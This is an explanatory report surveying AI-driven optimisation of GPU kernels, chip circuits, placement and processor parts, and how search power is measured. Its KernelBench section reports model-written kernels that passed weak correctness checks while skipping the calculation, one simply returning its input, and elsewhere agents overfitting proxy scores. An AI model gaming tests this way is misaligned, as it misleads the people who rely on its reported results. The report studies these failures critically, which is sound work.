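Many research groups have built elaborate harnesses for writing kernels. In JustGoal, Chen and colleagues asked whether these are still worth the trouble. They compared their short prompt with a reconstruction of Kernel Design Agents, an MIT harness that adds notes taken from production code, instructions for using profilers, a two-agent workflow and an official correctness checker. Both used Fable 5.1 with 24 hours per run, on four operations with three shapes each.

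In one version of the comparison, each run optimised a single shape. In the other, each run had to cover every workload in an operation's official definition, which lists between 3 and 100. The table gives average speeds over the same 12 shapes, relative to FlashAttention-4 for one operation and contest kernels for the other three.

| | One shape per run | Whole definition per run |
|---|---|---|
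| Short prompt only | 1.18× | 0.71× |
| Specialised harness | 1.12× | 0.97× |

The harness brought no overall gain on single shapes. It did better on two of the operations and worse on the other two, and with one run per task the difference between 1.18× and 1.12× is too small to rank the two set-ups. On whole definitions the harness was 1.37 times as fast, although neither set-up matched the reference kernels on average. Chen and colleagues suggest the model has trouble dividing many shapes into groups that need different treatment, but they did not test this.

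The reconstructed harness didn't help on single shapes, but MIT's original might have. MIT has not published all the prompts behind its latest kernels, so the reconstruction may be weaker. On nine of the shapes, MIT's released kernels averaged 1.29× and the reconstruction's only 0.91×.

Small additions to the prompt sometimes made a large difference. When the researchers told the agent to use NVIDIA's profiler, the speed of its code rose from 1.08× to 1.28× on one shape, from 0.90× to 1.17× on another and from 1.32× to 1.65× on a third. A longer set of instructions for reading the profiler's reports did not improve on this.

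AVO's own tests suggest something similar about knowledge but not about supervision. Its best kernel for one attention task took 18.4 microseconds with the full system, 18.8 without the library of manuals and existing code, and 34.6 without the mechanism that redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

### ForgeKernel, the MLSys contest and stronger baselines

Many of the same researchers then built a more elaborate system, *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which divides the work between an agent that plans the structure of a kernel and another that writes the code. The planning agent can run the existing expert kernel, time it and inspect its machine instructions, but it cannot see the source code. When progress stops, the planning agent can change the whole plan, so the coding agent doesn't spend days refining a poor structure. ForgeKernel also stores facts about the hardware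 that it has confirmed by experiment, and uses them in later tasks.

ForgeKernel reports an average gain of 10% over 29 configurations, but most of that gain comes from seven configurations where the baseline was a kernel from another AI system. The average gain on those was 39.4%. On the other 22, the baseline was an expert library, with cuDNN and NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS now among the candidates, and the average gain was 1.6%.

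The 1.6% may still understate what the system can do, because in the library comparisons each run stopped once it matched the expert kernel. For one attention kernel, the researchers used ForgeKernel's output as the new baseline and ran the system twice more, which increased its lead over the expert library from 0.3% to an estimated 15%. However, they report only the best run for each configuration, so the averages overstate how well a typical run performs.

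ForgeKernel also ranked first on four public leaderboards on 30 October 2026. On one of them, its kernels averaged 5.54 times the speed of the scoring baseline. Comparing this with the 1.6% shows that a speedup means little unless we know the baseline.

In the FlashInfer contest at the MLSys conference in 2026, the organisers ran the official tests. One entry, described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, used agents to write all the code, while people set the rules, supplied references and redirected the search when it stalled. Its mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The best entry in the track for people assisted by agents was 1.68 times as fast.

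The team received these results by email and could not appear among the prizewinners because of rules related to US export controls. The two entries differ by less than 2% and both involved AI, so we can't tell from the contest how human experts would have done alone. The results do suggest that either arrangement can beat a respected library on this operation.

The same team reports larger gains from its own tests, but at least one looks doubtful. Its sparse attention kernel was about 18 times as fast as the FlashInfer baseline. Chen and colleagues point out in *JustGoal* that the contest's baseline for this operation joins its inputs on every call, which makes FlashInfer's own kernel look slower than it is. On one workload the contest baseline took 585 microseconds, while they measured 13.7 for FlashInfer's kernel. The team probably used the contest's baseline, in which case most of its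 18-fold lead came from that extra work.

A similar issue affects the kernel that Cao and colleagues produced for attention with compressed memory. Single agents got stuck at 0.28 to 0.51 times the speed of the expert-written FlashInfer, after giving up on the chip's fastest matrix instructions because their first attempts gave wrong results. Cao and colleagues then used a supervising agent that repeatedly reorganised a team of agents around their current obstacle. With a larger budget, this team reached 1.21 times FlashInfer's speed and was faster on 36 of 47 production workloads. But FlashInfer's time includes a planning step, which production systems repeat only when the workload changes. On the attention calculation alone, the agents' kernel ran at 0.96 times FlashInfer's speed, though a user would still benefit from it because it needs no planning.

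### The KernelBench speedups after correction

The least favourable results for optimisers come from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks whose baseline is PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks. Under the usual rules, kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, made two corrections to the evaluator, and the average fell to 0.88 times. None of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

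One correction concerned the baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have units called Tensor Cores for multiplying matrices. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the programmer adds one line of code, with a small loss of precision. KernelBench had left this setting off. A model could therefore get a large "speedup" just by calling NVIDIA's matrix library with the setting on, which any engineer could do.

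The other correction was a held-out test. KernelBench had checked kernels only on random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues repeated the checks with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and excluded any kernel that failed. This caught kernels that worked only for small positive numbers, including one that returned its input. Such kernels can appear extremely fast because they skip the calculation, so even a few can raise the average.

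On tasks with a single operation, the held-out tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the fairer baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. On tasks that chain several operations, nearly all of the drop came from the fairer baseline, which lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×. The held-out tests then lowered it to 0.85×.

Although its average speedup was below 1, GPT-5.5 beat the corrected baseline on 53% of the tasks, so an engineer could still use its kernels where they were faster and keep PyTorch elsewhere. But 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did, which could be a problem in practice.

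### Why the results differ

The KernelBench result comes from a very different kind of test from the AVO and JustGoal results, which it seems to contradict. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for five separate answers to each task and kept the fastest correct one. The models could not run their code, see how fast it was or try to improve it.

In JustGoal, two of the agent's kernels would have counted as clear defeats if the researchers had stopped after its first answer. The first version of its Gated DeltaNet kernel ran at 0.41 times the speed of the contest kernel, but a later version beat the contest kernel by about 30%. In another session, its first backward attention kernel took 2,771 microseconds, and four hours later it had a version that took 1,166.

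The tasks also differ. Many KernelBench tasks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, for which PyTorch calls cuBLAS, a library that engineers have been refining for many years. Several of JustGoal's wins came on newer operations, which experts have had less time to work on. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the chained tasks.

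This gain was real and came from combining several operations into one kernel, so less data had to move to and from memory. PyTorch has a compiler that does this automatically, but Zhang and colleagues did not use it as a baseline. They expect the models would have compared less well against it on such tasks.

The models had changed as well. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in May 2026, before Fable 5.1 came out. Claude Opus 4.8, which appears in both studies, averaged 0.60× against PyTorch with single answers. In JustGoal's set-up, with up to a day per kernel and much stronger reference kernels, it averaged 0.51×. Fable 5.1 reached 1.18× on the same 12 shapes with the same prompt and time limit.

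## Have optimisers improved on professional chip designs?

Unlike a faulty kernel, which can be replaced overnight, a chip can't be rewired after it leaves the factory. Engineers therefore need strong evidence that an optimiser's circuit works before its size or speed matters. They also have to judge most designs from software estimates, because making a test chip is slow and expensive.

### From code to layout

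Engineers describe a digital chip in a language such as Verilog. This description, the *RTL* (register-transfer level) code, specifies which values the chip stores and how it calculates new ones in each clock cycle. *Logic synthesis* software turns the code into a *netlist*, a list of components and the connections between them. Most components are *standard cells*, tiny ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as combining two bits. Others are *macros*, much larger blocks such as memories.

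The next step is *placement*, in which engineers or their software choose a position for every macro and cell. Software then draws the wires, which is called *routing*. Engineers also check the timing to make sure every signal arrives before the clock cycle ends, and they may have to change the layout. When the design passes, the company sends it to be manufactured.

An optimiser can work at any of these stages. The usual measures of success are power, performance and area (*PPA*). A saving in the code can disappear later because synthesis software makes its own improvements to the code it receives, so measurements from late in the process are more informative.

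### Proving that a new circuit does the old job

Suppose that an optimiser replaces the circuit

(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

with

a AND (b OR c)

The new circuit has two gates instead of three. It has three inputs, so we can test all eight combinations of 0 and 1. But a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations, far too many to test.

*Formal equivalence checking* replaces the tests with a proof. The software feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which produces 1 only if the two outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates produce 1. It either proves that no such input exists or finds one, which gives the engineer an example of an input for which the new circuit goes wrong.

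The solver is fast because it can rule out many inputs at once. In the example, if a is 0, both circuits produce 0 whatever b and c are. If a is 1, both produce b OR c. These two steps cover all eight cases.

For a circuit that stores values, the software usually matches the storage elements in the two designs and checks the logic between them. This is harder if the optimiser has moved work from one clock cycle to another, because the storage elements no longer match. The proof shows only that the new circuit behaves like the old one, so any mistake in the old one remains.

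AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, to remove unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues say the circuit was already highly optimised, and the change had to pass verification before Google put it into an upcoming TPU. They give no figure for the saving, and synthesis software removes some redundant logic anyway, so we can't tell how much smaller the finished circuit became.

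### Adders designed by reinforcement learning

Adders are among the most common circuits on a chip, and engineers have been improving them since the 1950s. The difficulty is that when we add two binary numbers, a carry from the rightmost position may affect every position to its left.

We can describe any group of neighbouring positions with two bits. The first, g, is 1 if the group creates a carry. The second, p, is 1 if the group passes on a carry that reaches it from the right. For a left group L and a right group R, the combined values are

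g = g_L OR (p_L AND g_R)
p = p_L AND p_R

If we write this operation as ∘, a four-bit adder has to calculate x₁∘x₀, x₂∘x₁∘x₀ and x₃∘x₂∘x₁∘x₀. Working from right to left takes three operations in three steps, because each operation needs the previous result. The circuit can instead calculate x₃∘x₂ and x₁∘x₀ at the same time, then combine both x₂ and x₃∘x₂ with x₁∘x₀. This takes four operations but only two steps, so the adder is faster but larger.

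A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer can include or leave out an intermediate result. That allows up to 2⁴⁶⁵ designs, although not all work. Three regular patterns, published in 1960, 1973 and 1982, are still standard baselines.

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) trained reinforcement learning agents at NVIDIA to search this space. An agent starts from a simple adder and adds or removes one intermediate result at a time. If a change breaks the adder, a fixed procedure repairs it. Synthesis software then builds each version and reports its area and delay. The agent's neural network learns to predict how much each change will reduce area and delay over the following steps, so the agent can choose a change that helps only later. The team used 15 weightings of area against delay to obtain a range of designs.

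For each of the earlier adders, there was a new one that Pareto-dominated it. The largest savings in area were 16.0% for 32 bits and 30.2% for 64 bits, each at a single very short delay. The 32-bit adders saved 2% to 8% over much of the range of delays, and the 64-bit adders saved 12% to 20% in the middle of their range.

The team also tested seven of the adders with a leading commercial synthesis tool and an industrial set of standard cells. These adders had lower area and delay than the tool's own adders at all but the shortest of 12 delay targets. This is a strong result because the agents had trained only with open-source software and a different set of cells. But Roy and colleagues did not measure power, and they assumed that all the input bits arrive at the same time, which isn't always true inside a larger circuit.

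The researchers also tried an evaluator that took much less computation, a simple formula for area and delay. Their 32-bit adders scored better on it than all those from an earlier study that had used the same formula. But after synthesis, both sets of adders were worse than the pattern from 1960. The agents had learned to do well on the formula, which was a poor predictor of the real circuit's area and delay.

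### The AlphaChip dispute

The most bitter argument about AI in chip design is over placing macros. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place macros in under six hours. They claimed it beat human designers, an academic program called RePlAce and *simulated annealing*, a search method from the 1980s. Like STOKE, annealing sometimes accepts a worse design to escape a local optimum.

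Google's system, later named AlphaChip, places macros one at a time on a coarse grid. A simpler program then arranges the standard cells around them. Routing every layout would take too long, so the system scores it with a *proxy cost* that combines estimated wire length, the density of components and the congestion of wires. For each group of pins that need connecting, the estimated length is half the perimeter of the smallest box around them:

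length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

For pins at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 5), the estimate is 4 + 5 = 9. The proxy cost does not include timing.

Google first trained the network on 20 TPU blocks, a step known as pre-training. The *Nature* paper gave results for five other blocks. Google kept all these designs secret, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

Some of the first doubts came from inside Google. A second group there found that an improved version of simulated annealing did as well or better, but in 2022 Google declined to publish its paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an internal committee had decided the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google also fired a whistleblower, who sued the company and alleged fraud. The *Nature* authors deny the allegation. The Register (2023) reported that in March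 2022 they added a correction to their paper with a link to some of the code.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, published the first outside test in February 2023 and later expanded it into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They had to reconstruct parts of the method that Google had not released. In their tests, a commercial tool from Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by simulated annealing and then Google's method. A human designer from IBM also did better than Google's method.

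In *The False Dawn* (June 2023), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined these results with those of the internal Google group and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. That September the editors of *Nature* warned readers that they were investigating the claims in Google's paper. Kahng retracted his article introducing the paper, which had appeared in the same issue.

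A year later *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors, who also released a pre-trained model. Markov then published a longer version of his critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Goldie and colleagues replied the same month, pointing out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-authored the internal Google paper.

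### Baselines, pre-training and compute

The two sides disagree about which baselines are fair. Markov complains that the *Nature* paper gave no details of the human designers' skill or effort, used a weak version of annealing and ran RePlAce on a simplified netlist that RePlAce was not intended for. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the paper's lead authors object that the Cadence tool used in the San Diego tests was not available when they released their work in 2020. Markov replies that versions of the tool since 2019 perform about equally well on these designs.

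Google's best evidence is a blind test of AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. It also came first more often than the human experts did. But the TPU designs are secret and Google has not named the tools, citing licence terms, so nobody outside Google can check the result.

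The second disagreement is about pre-training, which the San Diego team left out of its first tests. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing a Go program without first training it on any games. In Google's test on Ariane, a public processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained one could produce in six.

However, Google's published instructions at the time also included results obtained without pre-training, because the company could not yet share its pre-trained model. Markov cites a later Google study in which pre-training on varied blocks made the search faster but did not improve the layouts. He also objects that the claimed six hours left out the pre-training, which took another 48 hours. Google has since released a pre-trained model but not the designs used to train it, so outsiders can't be sure that a test design wasn't among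 them.

The third disagreement is about compute. The *Nature* paper used 512 processes to collect experience and 16 graphics processors, while the first San Diego tests used 26 processes and eight graphics processors. Goldie and colleagues say the San Diego team also stopped training too early. Markov replies that annealing still won with equally little compute, and that it also won when the internal Google group gave both methods as much compute as the *Nature* paper used. The San Diego team later trained for longer, which improved some measures and worsened others.

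A smaller dispute concerns a step that the *Nature* paper didn't mention. The software used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped standard cells. The San Diego team found that these positions improved key measures by 7% to 10%. Goldie and colleagues say that this test created badly formed groups by piling all the components into one corner. In their own test without the step, wire length on one TPU block fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133, and timing became slightly worse. Each side tested only one design.

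In the expanded study, Cheng and colleagues answered several of Google's objections. They tested the newest AlphaChip release, both from scratch and starting from the pre-trained model, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process because Google had called the earlier ones outdated. They also measured PPA after routing instead of relying on the proxy cost. The table shows wire length after routing for three public designs, with the commercial tool's result set to 1.00.

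| Design | AlphaChip (best version) | Annealing | RePlAce | Commercial tool | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| BlackParrot | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| MemPool | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

AlphaChip's layouts needed more wire than the commercial tool's on all three designs. They needed slightly less than the human designer's on Ariane and slightly less than annealing's on MemPool, but AlphaChip did not consistently beat any of the other methods. Wire length is only one measure of a layout, and Cheng and colleagues say that Google's pre-training method and its performance on larger designs still need confirmation.

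By 2026 nobody outside Google had published a peer-reviewed replication of the original results, and Google had not published results on the standard public benchmarks. The company did not supply any when Communications of the ACM asked in 2024. The magazine's publisher has since attached an expression of concern to Markov's article while it investigates the content and his disclosures. Researchers are still trying to improve the method. For example, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too much experience to learn, and favours using human experts' work to learn what makes a good layout.

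Google has used AlphaChip in real chips, including 10 layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own use. Markov suggests that Google might use an inferior tool of its own on blocks that don't affect a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is worth billions to Google.

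It seems unlikely that the TPU team would keep accepting layouts it knew to be worse, so AlphaChip may well have improved on what Google's engineers had in 2020. But no independent evidence supports the wider claim that it beats the best existing tools, and the public tests are evidence against it.

### OpenAI's changes to its own chip and AMD's

In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its models had improved circuits in commercial chips, including Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. The engineers started with o3-mini in early 2025 and later used newer models. The models tried different ways to build arithmetic circuits and to divide calculations between clock cycles, which sometimes let two functions share the same hardware.

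One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder saved a similar area but still took two cycles. Standard-cell area fell by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies the same operation to many numbers at once, and 10% in the matrix unit. These figures exclude macros such as memories, so the percentage saving for the whole chip must be smaller.

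OpenAI had given somewhat different figures in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, it reported savings of 10% in the matrix unit and 8% in the SIMD unit (probably another name for the vector unit), and a 56% improvement in one multiplier. Its later vector unit figure may include more changes, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

OpenAI also worked with the chip company AMD. In that work, its model rewrote register-transfer level (RTL) code, used Synopsys tools to verify that each new version behaved like the old one, and measured the effect on power, performance and area (PPA). Some of the reported gains are better supported than others.

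| Circuits | Reported gain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño vector and matrix units | About 13% and 10% less standard-cell area | The OpenAI team's own estimate; the changed circuits work in the finished chip |
| AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | OpenAI's figure; AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacture |
| AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gains in PPA | AMD verified them, according to OpenAI |

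AMD's decision to manufacture some of the GPU changes is good evidence that its engineers found them useful. It doesn't confirm the 14% figure, which is the best result rather than an average. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it combined power, performance and area into one percentage. The CPU gains are smaller but better supported, although OpenAI is again the only source for what AMD verified.

The baselines were strong because AMD's engineers had already optimised these circuits heavily. OpenAI says that the GPU gains took less than five months, when they would normally take about a year. AMD's engineers might also have found these gains, but they may have stopped earlier because they had a deadline.

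### Designing whole processors

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor can carry out. The objective was *throughput*, the number of instructions per second:

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Suppose a processor completes half an instruction per cycle at 400 MHz, or 200 million instructions a second. A redesign that completes one instruction per cycle but runs at only 250 MHz is still 25% faster.

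In the first task, the models had to improve the existing code. In the second, they received only written requirements and templates for connecting the processor to the rest of the system. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Designs that passed both checks ran programs that the models had not seen. OpenAI estimated their clock speeds with synthesis software and gave the fastest design for each processor a score of 1.0.

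With about 112,000 tokens per run, all five models scored higher on the second task than on the first, for both processors. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on the first task. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference between the tasks may be partly because models that started from written requirements could leave out features of the original designs, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily show that the original designs were holding the models back.

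The test is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence about whether they can beat professional engineers. A score of 1.0 represents the best result in OpenAI's own tests, not the speed of a leading commercial processor. The area limit was also very loose. A product team would rarely accept a small embedded processor ten times larger than the old one, even if it was faster. The scores are also averages that include failures, so a model can rank higher by making fewer mistakes even if its best design is no faster.

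Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, gave its AI agents even more freedom, and they designed Frostbite, a processor with its own instruction set. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the agents read research papers, built simple models of different ideas and chose *interaction nets*, which date from 1990 and represent a program as a network. The processor runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so it can rewrite many at once.

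One program searches for ways to place five queens on a 5×5 chessboard so that none attacks another. As an interaction net, it needs 3,183 small operations, and the longest chain that has to run in order has 262. On average, about 12 operations can therefore run at the same time.

The agents wrote a detailed specification and a fast software model of the chip. They tried 58 changes, checked each against the specification, measured its effect on power in a simulated circuit, and kept 37. The company compared the result with a conventional processor core of similar size.

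| Programs | Performance per watt, relative to the conventional core |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59× |
| 10 that the agents used for tuning | 6.02× |
| 15 held out until the end | 3.83× |

The lower figure for the held-out programs suggests that the agents had partly fitted the design to the ten they could see. The 3.83× average is also raised by one program, a common image-processing operation, on which Frostbite did 23.12 times as well. The other 14 average about 3.4×. Frostbite was ahead on every held-out program, and its worst result was 1.15×.

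But nobody has manufactured the chip, and the power figures come from simulation. People at Architect Labs chose the 25 programs. The company won't name the other core, citing legal reasons, but TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes it as a simple design of the kind that phones use for light background tasks.

The two processors also do different jobs. Frostbite can't run existing software for x86 or Arm, the two most common types of processor, and its programs must be written in a new language, Vine. Engineers who design a conventional core have to support decades of old software, which uses space and power. Architect Labs has shown that agents can develop an unusual idea into a detailed design, but we don't know what human engineers would have achieved with the same freedom.

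### Evolved processor parts on unseen programs

*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, evolved only a few parts of a processor and kept the rest fixed, which makes comparison with human designs easier. It used Claude Opus 5 in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. Each search tried 100 designs and rejected any that exceeded its limits on area and power, usually set 30% above the starting design's values.

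The team evolved *prefetchers*, which load data into a *cache*, a small fast memory, before a program asks for it. The search used a simulator to score each design on 58 *traces*, recordings of what real programs do. The team then tested the best designs on 155 new traces, including 45 from Google, a source the search had not used. Over all 213 traces, the best evolved prefetcher for the first level of cache made a single-core processor 4.9% faster than the best published design. For the second level, the gain was 2.6%. Both gains were larger on the 155 new traces than on the 58 used in the search.

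The team also evolved rules for deciding which data to remove from a full cache. The simplest rule, LRU, removes the data that has gone unused the longest. One search started from LRU and another from Mockingjay, a leading human design. The table gives processor speed relative to LRU.

| Rule | 58 training traces | 155 held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 1.059× | 1.017× |
| Evolved from Mockingjay | 1.060× | 1.024× |
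| Evolved from LRU | 1.049× | 1.040× |

The rule evolved from LRU was the worst of the three on the training traces and the best on the held-out ones. On the Google traces, Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU, while the rule evolved from LRU was 1.3% slower. Without those traces, Mockingjay would be slightly ahead, at 1.064× against 1.057×. Human designs can also overfit the usual benchmarks, so the choice of test programs can decide whether the human or the evolved design performs better.

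People also influenced this result. Early searches that started from LRU kept arriving at Mockingjay's main idea, so Kypriotis and colleagues banned it in the prompt. The search then found a rule that estimates how much time the processor would lose if it had to fetch each piece of data again.

For *branch prediction*, in which a processor guesses which way a program will go next, the objective was performance per watt. The evolved predictor kept 97.6% of the speed of a leading human design in about a tenth of the area. It cut the whole processor's power use by 4.6%, so performance per watt rose by only about 2.4%. It was 0.12% faster than a human-designed predictor closer to its own size on the training traces, but 0.7% slower on the held-out ones.

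All these comparisons took place in simulation, against published designs. The equivalent parts in Intel, AMD and Apple processors may be better, but the companies don't publish full details of them.

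## How much does the result depend on search power?

*Agentic Architect* tried 100 designs in each search for a better processor part, while the search for gravitational-wave detectors took 1.5 million processor-hours. A longer search can't lower the best score found so far, but how much it raises that score depends on how the optimiser chooses its next designs and how quickly the evaluator scores each one.

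### The best of n random designs

The simplest optimiser draws designs at random, scores them and keeps the best. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and let p be the share of designs above some target. The chance that at least one of n random designs passes the target is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This chance reaches about 63% when n is 1/p, so 1/p is roughly the number of trials the target costs.

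| Target (standard deviations above the mean) | Trials needed (1/p) | Compared with the target above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | |
| 4 | 32,000 | 43 times as many |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110 times as many |
| 6 | 1 billion | 290 times as many |

On average, the best of 1,000 designs is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 is about 4.9 above it. Searching a thousand times as many designs therefore increases the gain over an average design by only about half.

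A better proposer can save far more trials. Suppose the speeds of random kernels are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the engineers' kernel runs at 160. Random search would need about a billion trials to match it. A proposer whose kernels average 130, with the same spread, would need about 740.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the independent researcher Travis Smith had a language model write 114 separate programs for finding DNA motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins attach to. The scores averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.074. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 15 programs would average about 0.89. When Smith drew repeatedly from the actual scores, the best of 15 averaged 0.846. Very good programs were rarer than a bell curve predicts, so extra trials raised the best score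 by less.

### Optimisation power in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how far an optimiser has got in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all possible designs, find the share that are at least as good as the one the optimiser produced, and calculate

power in bits = −log₂(share)

A hypothetical filter made of 20 pixels, each either metal or empty, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible layouts. If 1,024 of them are at least as good as the engineers' layout, the share is 1/1,024 and the engineers achieved 10 bits. If only 16 are at least as good as the optimiser's layout, the share is 1/65,536 and the optimiser achieved 16 bits. The best layout would score 20 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of random trials needed to do as well.

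The optimiser's lead of six bits means its layout is 64 times rarer than the engineers'. The lead doesn't measure how much better the filter works, and the difference could be too small for a customer to notice.

The result also depends on what we count as a random design. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares outcomes with a default distribution, which is what we would expect if the optimiser did nothing or took some standard action. To compare an optimiser with engineers, a sensible default might be the drafts of competent engineers. A layout that is one in a million among random pixels could be ordinary among those drafts.

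Several readers raised a more serious objection in the comments, that the measure ignores how much effort the search takes. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, though a few lines of code can produce either one. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts for less, but the task seems much harder.

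Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who could only try random outputs and learn whether each passed. His measure describes how small the target is, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for hitting small targets efficiently in many fields. He also accepted that we can't calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

### Why structure matters

In the 20-pixel filter, the number of evaluations needed for the same 20 bits depends heavily on how the evaluator scores layouts. If the score is the number of pixels that match the best layout, a hill climber can change one pixel at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and finish after at most 21 evaluations. If the score is 1 for the best layout and 0 for every other, the optimiser can only try layouts one after another, which takes about 524,000 evaluations on average.

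In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the *no-free-lunch theorem*. They showed that any two optimisers that never repeat a design do equally well after the same number of trials, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of designs. Hill climbing, random search and a method that deliberately moves towards lower scores therefore all do equally well on average.

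An example with three designs shows why. If A, B and C can each be good or bad, there are eight possible assignments. If the optimiser tries A and finds that it is good, four assignments remain. B and C are each good in two of those four, so the first trial gives no clue about which to try next.

This does not rule out a generally useful optimiser, because nearly all the assignments in the average are noise, in which a design's score is unrelated to the scores of similar designs. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label the filter's layouts good or bad, but fewer than 2^80,001 evaluators fit into 10,000 characters of code, so engineers could never write down most of the problems the theorem covers.

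Real artefacts obey physical laws or the rules of a programming language, and similar designs often behave similarly. Changing a can's radius by a millimetre, for example, changes the amount of metal only slightly. An optimiser can exploit such regularities if its search method suits them. A gradient method relies on smooth changes, and a genetic algorithm relies on good parts remaining useful in new combinations. A language model has learned from a great deal of human work, so its first guesses may be far better than random ones.

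### Language models against a genetic algorithm

A search for quantum error-correcting codes allows a rough comparison of proposers. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are so unreliable that engineers spread information over many of them. A code labelled [n, k, d] stores k qubits of information in n physical qubits. Its *distance*, d, is the smallest number of faulty qubits that can undetectably corrupt the information. A common figure of merit is kd²/n, which is higher for codes that store more information, protect it better and use fewer physical qubits.

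In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for new bivariate bicycle codes, each of which is defined by two short polynomials. Their system, built at IBM, used language models to evolve Python programs that generate the polynomials. The best-known bivariate bicycle code is the [144, 12, 12] "gross code", which has a figure of merit of 12.

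The team scored each search method by adding up the highest k it found for codes on each of eight grid shapes. This proxy ignores distance, but a computer can calculate it quickly and exactly.

| Search | Evaluations | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,000 | 172 |
| Random | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on the polynomials' exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on generating programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
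| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

Ten times as many random trials raised the score by only about 70%. The genetic algorithm that changed programs scored highest by a wide margin, close to the maximum possible score of 1,080. But every code it ended with had a distance of at most 2, so none of them could correct even one error. Another genetic algorithm, which changed the exponents directly, found some codes with distances of 4 to 6, but their figures of merit were no higher than 4.

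The language models' search found better codes once the team had checked the distances. One was a [288, 16, 12] code with a figure of merit of 8. A [288, 24, 12] code appeared to reach 12, but it consisted of two separate gross codes.

This doesn't prove that language models are better proposers. Cruz-Benito and colleagues point out that the budgets were unequal and that the genetic algorithm on programs received no feedback about distance. The language models did receive it, although it was often badly wrong. The early campaigns also started from a 300-line program written by people, which already contained the polynomial pattern behind the [288, 16, 12] code.

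In the clearest example of insight from a model, the model identified that the code with the highest k kept its two variables in separate polynomials, and it rewrote the program to concentrate on such codes. This raised the program's score by 40%. A genetic algorithm that only changes numbers and rearranges parts of the program would be unlikely to make that change. But all the codes of this kind had a disappointingly low distance of 2 or 4.

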